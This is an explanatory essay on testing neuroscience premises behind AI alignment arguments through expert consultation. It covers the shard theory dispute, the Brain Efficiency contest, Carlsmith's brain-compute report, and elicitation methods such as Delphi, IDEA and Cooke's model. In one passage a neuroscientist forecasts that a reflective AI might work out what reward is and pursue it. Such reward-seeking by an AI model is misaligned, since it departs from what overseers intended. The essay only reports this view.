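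His main evidence was heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic variation. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version,

heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

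If identical twins' scores for political conservatism correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, the heritability is 0.4, about the figure Miller gives for political values. Growing up in the same home accounts for another 0.05, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the remaining 0.55.

Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. Average heritability was 0.49, and the shared home usually made little difference. He listed studies that found some heritability in food preferences, moral intuitions, religiosity and choice of partner. He also argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, yet the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Finally, he cited brain-imaging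 studies that found heritable differences in the connections of the cortex as well as in the older structures beneath it.

Miller also attacked the reasoning behind the assumption. The shard theorists had argued that the genome cannot make people fear death directly, because the concept of death forms during life at no predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot target it. Miller replied that genes don't need to target anything, because variants that happen to build a slightly better organ spread through the population. He added that if the shard theorists were right, evolution could not have produced a heart or a retina. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a heart grows in the same place in everyone, and the dispute is over whether the concept of death does too.

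### What heritability shows about learned values

Heritability describes differences between people, not how any one person came to have a trait, as Miller says in his own account of the field.

Two babies could both learn to like apple juice in the way shard theory describes, but one could end up liking it more because her genes make her sugar circuit respond more strongly. A twin study would then find that liking juice is heritable, although no gene contains anything about juice. The effect could grow with age, since a child who enjoys juice more will seek it out more.

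Turner had used mathematics to make the same point. Mathematical skill seems to be heritable, but he thought evolution was unlikely to have hard-coded it, since our ancestors had little use for it. Genes might instead make some people better at learning mathematics by adjusting the learning rate in some brain regions or the initial random wiring of neurons.

One of the two shard theorists thanked Miller for the references but replied that Miller had misread the assumption. He argued that reward circuits could differ between the sexes or switch on at different ages, and genes could affect which parts of the cortex acquire insulation around their nerve fibres, without the genome specifying a circuit for recognising a dog. The reply succeeds on this point, because Miller's figures refute the view that differences in values come only from upbringing, which Pope and Turner had not claimed.

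The reply was less reassuring about how much the assumption matters. Its author said that random wiring was not essential to the process by which reward shapes values, and Miller had also doubted that it was foundational. But the reply's author added that if the assumption were false, he would start to wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found, and would put less weight on that process. The assumption is therefore close to critical for the claim that reward built most of what people value, though the claim that reward can build shards does not need it.

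Another commenter, who broadly shared Miller's objections, asked a question that seems more useful than the original dispute. If evolution has tuned the settings of human learning, could an AI acquire similar settings, and how far off could they be before its values stopped resembling ours? Miller's evidence bears on this because genetic differences account for a good part of the variation in people's values. If they do so by adjusting how people learn, a developer who copied the learning process would have to get those adjustments roughly right too. Pope's ambitious plan would face this difficulty even if the wiring of the cortex were entirely random at the start.

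Another specialist thought a different part of shard theory, its account of humans, was wrong in important ways. Commenting on a later critique of the theory, he described a 23-year career in computational cognitive neuroscience, with a focus on the reward system. He wrote that the theory is right about how networks trained by reinforcement learning come to behave, and that such networks should be fairly easy to align. But he argued that people also hold explicit goals, which they choose through a separate process, and that competing shards cannot hide their predictions from each other because complex thinking passes through consciousness. He expected human-level AI to need explicit goals too, and thought a system able to reflect on its own training might work out what reward is and start to pursue it. Shard theorists say trained systems will not do this by default.

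He and Miller both rejected the theory's account of people, but only his objection has much bearing on machines. It is also a forecast about how developers will build future systems, and a career in neuroscience gives him limited authority on that subject.

### The Brain Efficiency contest

In his essay "Brain Efficiency", Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is at or near a physical limit, where no conventional device could improve on its speed, energy use or memory bandwidth without doing worse on one of the others. He thought this undermined the fear that an AI could rapidly redesign itself into something far beyond human ability.

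A reader who found the argument persuasive and had given a talk on it decided that it needed a public debate between experts. He announced a prize for checking Cannell's claims, and Cannell helped pay for it. The contest drew more than 100 technically informed comments. According to the organiser's report, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the four winners were Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and two people using the pseudonyms DaemonicSigil and spxtr, and each received $150. The organiser described himself as a layman and said he had rewarded arguments that seemed to him novel, substantive and technical. He gave no credit for general arguments about whether AI would improve itself explosively or destroy humanity.

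Much of the debate concerned the energy needed to move information along a wire. Cannell pictured a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each holding one bit. To travel along the wire, a bit has to be copied from tile to tile, and each copy overwrites whatever the next tile held. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cannell's lower bound was about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit for every millimetre of wire. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so the bound allows each tile 10⁻²⁰ joules, a little over three times Landauer's minimum.

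Byrnes rejected the tile model, using the example of a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Even at half the speed of light, a signal crosses that wire in less than a picosecond, over a hundred times faster than the voltage rises, so the voltage rises together along the whole wire. No part of the wire ever holds a different bit from its neighbour, so nothing gets overwritten and Landauer's principle doesn't apply. Byrnes said he would believe Cannell's claim about noise in wires only if someone could derive it from the formulas in the noise chapter of an electronics textbook.

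Byrnes and Cannell made little progress. According to Byrnes, Cannell kept arguing from the tile model that Byrnes had to be wrong, and Byrnes kept arguing from the standard equations that Cannell had to be wrong.

Erdil suggested looking for an ordinary cable that broke the bound, since the bound should hold for any wire if it was a law of physics. He doubted that such a cable existed. Spxtr then did the calculation for 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, in which a 5 GHz signal loses 10.9 decibels over that distance, according to its specifications. Spxtr assumed an input of 1 watt and no noise except from heat in the cable, at its maximum rated temperature of 100 °C.

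| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power that arrives | 1 W × 10^(−10.9/10) | 0.081 W |
| Power lost as heat | 1 − 0.081 | 0.919 W |
| Noise power, kTB | 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 373 × 5 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ W |
| Capacity, B log₂(1 + signal/noise) | 5 × 10⁹ × 31.6 | 1.58 × 10¹¹ bits per second |
| Heat per bit per millimetre | 0.919 / (1.58 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵) | 0.058 femtojoules |

B is the bandwidth, 5 GHz, and the capacity formula is the Shannon-Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without error. The result is about 170 times lower than Cannell's bound. The original comment gave the arriving power as 94 milliwatts instead of 81, but this hardly changes the answer. Making the noise a hundred times stronger raises the figure only to about 0.07. Spxtr concluded that wires inside real processors use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of engineering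 constraints rather than fundamental physical limits.

The coaxial cable example shows that the bound does not hold for all wires. It does not prove that a brain-sized device could do as well, because a coaxial cable is much thicker than a nerve fibre or a wire on a chip, and Cannell had allowed that some kinds of connection could avoid the energy loss if they were large enough. In a separate analysis, DaemonicSigil similarly found that Cannell's figure for the energy needed to erase a bit reliably was not universal.

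The organiser went from very sympathetic to much more sceptical. He called the tile model "likely invalid" and said he had not realised how far Cannell's views departed from established physics. He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in the design of brains and computers were sensible.

The prize was for technical arguments, but some of the most useful comments questioned what followed from the technical claims. One commenter, who expected no prize for it, pointed out that energy efficiency might not matter, because a computer that matched a person while using 1,000 times the power of a brain would still cost less to run than the local minimum wage. The brain uses about 20 watts, so such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $3 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agreed, though he thought efficiency would matter for robots and for the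 total number of such machines the world could power. Another commenter accepted Cannell's main background claims but denied that they were much evidence about whether an AI could improve itself quickly.

These commenters question whether the premise is critical. If it isn't, most of the effort in the contest went into checking a claim whose truth would change few decisions. An organiser could avoid this by working out what depends on the premise before paying people to check it.

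### Finding the right specialism

Cannell's claim was about the brain, but the objections that swayed the organiser came from physics and electrical engineering. Someone checking the claim would naturally have gone to a neuroscientist, and a specialist in synapses might have accepted every statement about synapses and had no reason to question the formula for a wire.

One commenter did raise neuroscience, asking how a synapse could be close to any thermodynamic limit when each signal releases thousands of molecules and lets thousands of ions through the cell membrane, all of which the cell must then pump back. Readers need to know both fields to judge Cannell's answer, which was that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, since it also stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and updates it.

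It therefore makes sense to break a claim into parts before choosing whom to ask. With shard theory, a developmental neurobiologist could say how far genes specify the cortex's wiring, a behaviour geneticist could say what twin studies imply, and a machine-learning researcher would have to judge whether any of this applies to trained networks. Miller was well placed to answer the question about twin studies, but the assumption he attacked is mainly within the neurobiologist's expertise.

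### Carlsmith's documented consultation

The most thorough consultation of this kind began at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI systems would be able to do what people can. Joseph Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, estimated in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform the brain's cognitive tasks.

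Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. In his acknowledgements, he names 25 in neuroscience and eight in other fields, including several physicists, because one of his four methods relied on Landauer's principle. Open Philanthropy spoke to David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute about whether that principle applies to the brain's computation, and to the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter about the complexity of processes in the brain. Six more neuroscientists, whom Carlsmith does not name, read a late draft.

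With the experts' approval, Open Philanthropy published notes of the conversations. The notes are summaries rather than transcripts, and Carlsmith's endnotes cite them point by point, so readers can check the views attributed to each professor. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* also records that some points arose in conversation and some in writing, that a few dated from a 2018 talk with a different analyst, and that Riedel, a physicist, had read drafts of the report. The notes in *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* have the same format.

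Carlsmith was careful to specify what he was asking. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the task to planning a bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. One can try to work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do the same job, but this doesn't show what the smallest possible number is, and the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge may have no clear answer. An expert asked how powerful the brain is might have answered any of these three questions.

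Where experts disagreed, he reported both sides:

| Question | Views favouring a simpler model | Views favouring caution |
|---|---|---|
| How detailed must a model of a neuron be? | A number of experts, including Anthony Zador, expected fairly simple models to be enough | Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, doubted that very simple models would do |
| Do a neuron's branching inputs add much computation? | Various experts accepted an argument that the tree shape limits it | Shaul Druckmann was sceptical |
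| Does the randomness of synapses add much? | Paul Christiano thought a computer could imitate it cheaply | De Schutter thought the brain might manipulate it in complex ways |

Carlsmith also gave prominence to a result that implied the brain needs far more computation than he estimated. Beniaguev and colleagues had needed a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculated that running this network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and he checked the figure with the study's lead author. Multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ for the whole brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent. Readers can adjust his estimate if they disagree with his reasons for giving the study little weight: it was a single unpublished result, a smaller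 network might do as well, and the study aimed to predict the neuron's voltage more precisely than the brain may require.

The documentation has gaps, and Carlsmith points out some of them. He expected that many computational neuroscientists with an opinion would accept fairly simple models, but acknowledged that very few of the comments behind this were public. He also refers to "a number of experts" and "various experts", so readers can't tell whether five out of six agreed or five out of thirty. The experts did not all answer the same questions, so a meaningful tally may not have been possible. Structured elicitation addresses this by asking everyone the same questions.

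### A procedure for asking

These cases suggest a simple routine for a researcher who has found a critical premise and wants to know whether specialists accept it:

1. Write the claim in a sentence or two, and ask about that sentence.
2. Ask for the strongest evidence against it.
3. Consult people from opposing camps.
4. Send each person a summary of their answers to correct, and publish it with their permission.

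Writing the claim down prevents some of the confusion seen in the shard theory debate. Miller and the shard theorists meant different things by a randomly wired cortex, and neither side noticed until after he had published. The same thing happened with "wireheading". Miller took it to include television, video games and other ways of getting rewards without doing anything useful for survival, and objected that people do this constantly. The commenter he was answering meant a wire in the brain, which hardly anyone wants. A better question for a neurobiologist would be "Do genes determine the connections between individual neurons in the human cortex at birth, or only the general layout and the rules for learning?"

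Asking for contrary evidence gives the expert permission to disagree. An expert asked "Does this look right?" may just say yes, especially if they are busy and have only skimmed the argument. "What result would a critic cite?" is harder to answer without thinking, and the researcher can look up the answer. A counterexample that a non-specialist can check is even better. The organiser of the Brain Efficiency contest could not referee a dispute about electrons in metal, but anyone with a calculator can follow the calculation for the cable.

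A researcher could send the audited version of the dopamine claim to Uchida's laboratory and to Namboodiri's, which are in opposing camps. If both accepted the wording, that would mean more than enthusiasm from either one, because each has reason to object to anything that favours the other. If they objected to different words, the researcher would know which words are contested.

Publishing experts' comments lets other people correct them, and it keeps one expert's private remark from being reported as the view of neuroscientists in general. Some experts will speak freely only in private. Carlsmith's use of six unnamed readers is a reasonable compromise, though outsiders can't follow up on their comments.

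### Why experts may mislead without meaning to

Experts who agree to be interviewed are rarely typical of their field. Suppose a field is evenly split on a claim, and 60 per cent of its supporters agree to talk to an alignment researcher but only 20 per cent of its opponents do. Three quarters of the people interviewed will then support the claim (0.30 / 0.40). Carlsmith warned that his own sample probably leaned towards lower estimates, because it depended on who was willing to discuss the subject and whom other experts recommended. Interviewing more people found in the same way would not remove this bias.

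A contest may attract critics instead. The Brain Efficiency prize was open to Cannell's supporters, but it rewarded novel arguments, and someone who had checked his figures and found them correct might have had little new to add. The number of hostile comments is therefore weak evidence of how many specialists thought he was wrong. The arguments have to be judged one by one, which was difficult for a lay judge, who praised Byrnes for his patience and open-mindedness as well as his learning. A patient and courteous person can still be wrong, and a layman may find a debater's manner easier to assess than the physics.

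Politeness can hide disagreement in an interview. An expert who thinks a theory is confused may call it "interesting" and move on to the part they can help with. Letting experts approve the notes makes them more willing to talk, but also lets them soften what they said. Written comments on a draft may be franker, and a researcher can ask the expert to estimate the probability that a particular sentence is false.

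Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and defer too much to experts. Many of the people Carlsmith spoke to said that opinions about how much detail a brain model needs, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling, the assumptions they were trained in, or wanting their own research to matter. De Schutter said that many common simplifications lack solid scientific foundations. A researcher who recorded only the experts' conclusions would have missed this, so researchers should also ask experts for their reasons.

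### When an outsider may disagree

A well-read outsider can be right to reject what a specialist says. When experts are divided, everyone has to disagree with some of them. Specialists may also be answering a different question from the outsider's. Carlsmith points out that a neuroscientist normally asks which model will best advance her research with the data and computers she has, while he wanted to know which model would be enough in principle. She might reasonably work with simple models while believing that the brain is much more complicated, or the reverse.

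An outsider can sometimes test a method by applying it to a system for which the answer is already known. Carlsmith imagined estimating the power of a graphics chip as he had estimated the brain's, by counting its smallest working parts and how often they act. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, which suggests 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴, so the method overestimates by a factor of about 200,000. This check requires no knowledge of neurons, but it gives a reason to doubt estimates that start from counting synapses. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran a similar test, applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely. The methods revealed patterns in the data but failed to explain how the chip processes information.

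Cannell was also an outsider who knew a good deal about chips, brains and thermodynamics, and he convinced at least one intelligent reader who couldn't check the physics. But Byrnes could derive the standard equations for wires from first principles, and engineers rely on them every day. Carlsmith was working on a question on which neuroscientists have no consensus, and he said where his judgement differed from that of the people he had consulted. An outsider who disagrees with a settled result needs to find the step in its derivation that fails. On an open question, an outsider only needs to give the specialists' reasons in terms they would accept and explain why other evidence seems to outweigh them.

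## Structured elicitation of expert judgement

Participants in a structured elicitation all answer the same questions, unlike the experts Carlsmith consulted. They give numerical answers, which the organisers combine using a rule they chose beforehand.

Someone who asks a few acquaintances instead of running a structured elicitation will probably choose them by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), experts predicted how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. They largely agreed on the ranking, but it was a poor guide to who did well. Experts also misjudge how much they know. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) examined 33 professional studies and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts gave probabilities that fitted the true answers acceptably well.

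### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A moderator then sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and the experts may revise their own. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the moderator invites anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it. For example, if the middle half of a panel put a claim's probability between 30 and 60 per cent, the moderator would invite an expert who said 90 to defend or reconsider that figure.

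Anonymity in the Delphi method lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one and keeps anyone from dominating the conversation. The 2017 review *Making better decisions in groups* reports that Delphi has produced better decisions than unconstrained discussion on various tasks.

Delphi also pushes people towards the middle of the group's answers, since only those outside it have to justify themselves. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that opinions usually converged strongly from round to round, but a panel can converge on a wrong answer. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Convergence is a particular drawback for someone checking a borrowed finding, who needs to know how much specialists disagree.

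### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private answers and feedback but does not aim for consensus. Its name stands for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each participant looks into the question alone, then gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. Members compare their evidence and sort out any differences in how they read the question.
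3. **Estimate.** Each participant privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines these mathematically.

Participants choose their own confidence level because an earlier experiment found that this reduces overconfidence. The facilitator then converts all the ranges to a common level, often 80 per cent. Suppose someone's best estimate is 10 and they are 60 per cent sure that the true value lies between 6 and 16. The facilitator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80/60, which gives a lower bound of 10 − 4 × 1.33 ≈ 4.7 and an upper bound of 10 + 6 × 1.33 ≈ 18. Participants see the converted range and can change it if it doesn't match what they believe.

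*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the method on 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which could later be scored. The researchers invited 305 people. Seventy-six completed the first round, working alone, and 58 stayed for the second. The researchers assigned participants to eight groups at random and ran the exercise by email and conference call over five weeks.

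The typical group was more accurate than the typical individual in both rounds, and in the second round six of the eight groups were each more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80 per cent ranges contained the true value about 69 per cent of the time in the first round and 77 per cent in the second. Of the 44 people who changed any of their best estimates, 36 became more accurate.

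Some of the largest gains came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant predicted that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, then realised during the discussion that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Experts on the brain are just as likely to misread a question, as the shard theorists and Miller did with "randomly wired".

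Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. This result may not carry over to neuroscience, where a newcomer could have trouble understanding the question. The study also had no control group that revised its answers without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model also tests each expert. Besides the questions the organisers care about, experts answer calibration questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers at the time, but the organisers do or soon will.

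For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, her 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles. She thinks the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Over ten questions, a calibrated expert's four intervals should contain, on average, 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so too many true values fall in the outer two intervals.

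Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch with the statistic

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For an expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, this comes to

20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × (1.075 − 0.324) ≈ 15.0

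The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is calculated from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation with so few questions.

| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
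| Well calibrated or too cautious | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| Guesses too low | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7.6 | 0.06 |

The last expert's 90 per cent ranges contain nine of the ten true values, as they should, but she scores badly because nearly all the values are above her medians. The second expert's result shows a weakness of the score, because ten questions are too few to tell whether he gave ranges so wide that they could hardly miss.

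Cooke therefore also calculates an information score, which is higher when an expert's probabilities are more concentrated. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Calibration affects the weight much more, because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands. If the very overconfident expert had four times the information score of the well-calibrated one, her weight would still be less than a hundredth of his (0.002 × 4 against 0.83 × 1). Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

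### Whether the weights help

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions with weighting them equally. It covered 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights did better in 32 of them, but this test favours performance weights because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result.

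For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 per cent of the calibration questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. They scored higher because their forecasts were about twice as informative. Their calibration score was only about three quarters of the simple average's, so a reader who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence has less reason to use them.

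Earlier tests gave conflicting results. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast for the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Cooke considers this test biased and gives the example of two forecasters predicting coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 0.8, and the other 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails they have equal weight, so the combined forecast is 0.5. If the tester removes one tail, the first forecaster seems to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. A missing head also gets 0.32, so the test makes performance weighting look worse than it is whichever toss the tester removes.

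Much of the benefit of performance weighting may be available with equal weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts. Performance weighting improved on the simple average of the experts' medians by 65 per cent. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights, then taking the median, improved on it by 46 per cent. A researcher who can't find ten good calibration questions should therefore still ask for ranges as well as best guesses. Cooke has an interest in performance weighting because it is his own method, but the equal-weight result does not depend on it.

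The way an organiser averages ranges also matters. Suppose one expert is nearly certain that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and another that it lies between 90 and 100. Averaging their bounds gives a range of 45 to 55, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging their probabilities keeps both ranges plausible and gives the values between them almost no probability. Hemming and colleagues averaged bounds, as IDEA prescribes. Colson and Cooke reviewed this approach and reported that it failed a calibration test at the 5 per cent level in 18 of the 33 studies. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers running rare-disease trials, calls the evidence mixed but says that combining distributions may work better.

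### Surveys of brain researchers

A survey is quicker than any of these procedures because respondents answer once, without discussion or calibration questions. The survey closest to alignment researchers' questions is about memory. A 2016 review by leading memory researchers claimed a "clear consensus" that the brain stores memories in specific assemblies of synapses. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists whether they agreed.

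Between August and October 2024, they emailed one group that had published on the physical basis of memory and another that had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| | Memory specialists | COSYNE neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Completed every mandatory question | 25 | 205 |
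| Payment | $75 | $20 |

The survey had 28 questions and took about 20 minutes, and 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than molecular details. That is a clear majority but hardly the consensus that the 2016 review described.

Fewer respondents agreed with a claim that seems to follow from this one. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that someone with advanced enough science could read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, including its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since a person might think that memories are stored in the connections but that reading them also requires recordings of brain activity. Still, citing only the 70.5 per cent would make the field look more united than it is.

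Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that technicians had preserved an animal's brain perfectly with a chemical fixative and deep cooling, and to estimate the probability that it would still hold enough information to decode at least some memories. The median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 per cent and around 75 per cent, so a report that gave only the median would leave out the main finding, which is that respondents were split. The specialists' median was 30 per cent and the conference group's was 50 per cent, but with so few specialists this difference could easily be chance.

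Respondents also guessed what their colleagues would say, and these guesses had a correlation of 0.76 with their own answers. This is a reason to be wary when one neuroscientist says in conversation what "most neuroscientists" think.

More than nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so the questions about preserved brains could not have influenced people's decisions to take part. This reduces the worry about bias, but people with strong views about memory may still have been more likely to reply. The organisers have also written about brain preservation as a possible route to longer life. They have published the full text of the survey, so readers can check it for leading questions.

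Nobody has ever decoded this kind of memory from a preserved brain, so the respondents had no past results to learn from, and nobody can yet score their estimates. Some who agreed with the statement about connections added that it could "go either way" or was "wild speculation". Consciousness science has the same scoring problem. *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) surveyed researchers in that field. A survey can record opinions about which theory of consciousness is right, but there is no established answer to check them against.

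### Turning a premise into questions

An alignment researcher might want to know whether "the brain builds people's values out of reward". Neuroscientists could agree with this sentence while meaning quite different things by "values" and "reward", and no result would prove any of them wrong. Three narrower questions would be more useful:

1. A laboratory records 200 dopamine neurons in mice exploring a maze. What percentage will respond less to an expected reward than to an unexpected one?
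2. Experimenters block the dopamine response to sugar while mice learn that a tone comes before it. How much will the mice lick after the tone, as a percentage of licking in untreated mice?
3. Adults take up an unfamiliar hobby for a month, and a random half of them earn money for each session. Six months after the payments stop, how many more minutes a week will that half spend on the hobby than the other half?

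The maze question is about how general the prediction-error signal is, and the dopamine-blocking question is about whether learning depends on it. The hobby question comes closest to values as shard theory defines them, because it concerns a preference that outlasts the reward. The answer could even be negative if being paid makes the hobby feel like work.

Each question has a numerical answer, so experts can give the three quantiles that Cooke's method requires. Before sending out the questions, the researcher would need to specify details such as the size of the reward, the region where the neurons lie and the date by which the data will be available. Experiments that a laboratory is about to run, or has finished but not published, would be best, and they would also make good calibration questions. IDEA groups have already predicted which published findings will replicate, and *Reimagining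 peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes their predictions as accurate.

The researcher should also decide in advance which answers would change the argument. If the experts expect the effect on the hobby to be close to zero, a supporter of the original sentence can always reply that money is the wrong kind of reward. That may be right, but it is more convincing if the supporter said so before seeing the estimates.

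### What agreement can show

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read the same textbooks and learned the same methods. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n experts' estimates is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten experts has a variance of 0.55σ². Two independent experts would have a variance of 0.5σ², which no number of experts with that correlation could beat. Consistent with this, Hemming and colleagues found that the average of all 58 participants on the reef questions was no more accurate than a typical group of five to nine. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore look for people from different laboratories and traditions rather than for more people.

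Experts can also agree for good reasons before a question is settled. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storing memories, but that the evidence is still not conclusive. The 70.5 per cent of surveyed experts who said memories are stored mainly in the connections between neurons may well be right. But their agreement is a summary of the existing evidence, so an author who cites both the studies and the survey is partly counting the same evidence twice.

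Neuroscientists have no special authority over the transfer step. The median respondent in the memory survey gave a 50% chance that someone would build a complete working emulation of a human brain by about 2125. That date depends on funding and on progress in scanning and computing, as well as on how the brain works.

Splitting the work between two panels makes more sense. Neuroscientists can estimate the probability that the claim about the brain is true, and machine-learning researchers can estimate how likely the conclusion about AI would be if that claim were true. If the first panel estimates 70 per cent and the second 30 per cent, the probability that the claim and the conclusion are both true is only 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.3), although the conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

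## Predictions registered in advance

Before a laboratory tests a claim, anyone who relies on that claim can predict the result. Preregistration puts the prediction in a dated public record, usually with a plan for analysing the data. The record is useful because people misremember what they expected, and almost any result looks predictable once somebody has explained it.

### Errors that registration prevents

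A researcher who records brain waves has to choose which electrode to analyse, which stretch of time to measure, whether to use the peak or the average, and whose data to leave out. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of finding one by accident, a researcher who tries 12 independent analyses has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Analyses of the same recordings overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above the 5 per cent that a reader assumes. If the researcher named one analysis beforehand, readers can check whether it is the one in the paper.

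A journal accepts a registered report before the results are known, so even disappointing results get published and a literature audit can find them. Neuroeconomists have used this format for a study of the hormone oxytocin and have run prediction markets on brain-imaging results.

Registration doesn't improve a bad measure. If a questionnaire gives a different answer every week, a registered study that uses it will be just as unreliable as an unregistered one. Nor does registration help if rival theories make the same prediction. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds between two theories as follows:

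new odds = old odds × P(result | theory A) / P(result | theory B)

TD learning and ANCCR both predict the pattern in the 1997 dopamine recordings. If TD learning makes the pattern 95 per cent likely and ANCCR makes it 90 per cent likely, observing it multiplies the odds of TD learning over ANCCR by only 1.06. A result that was 80 per cent likely under TD learning and 20 per cent likely under ANCCR would multiply those odds by 4. Supporters of the two theories are more likely to find such a result if they look for it together, as they would in an adversarial collaboration.

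### A replication that rescued a theory

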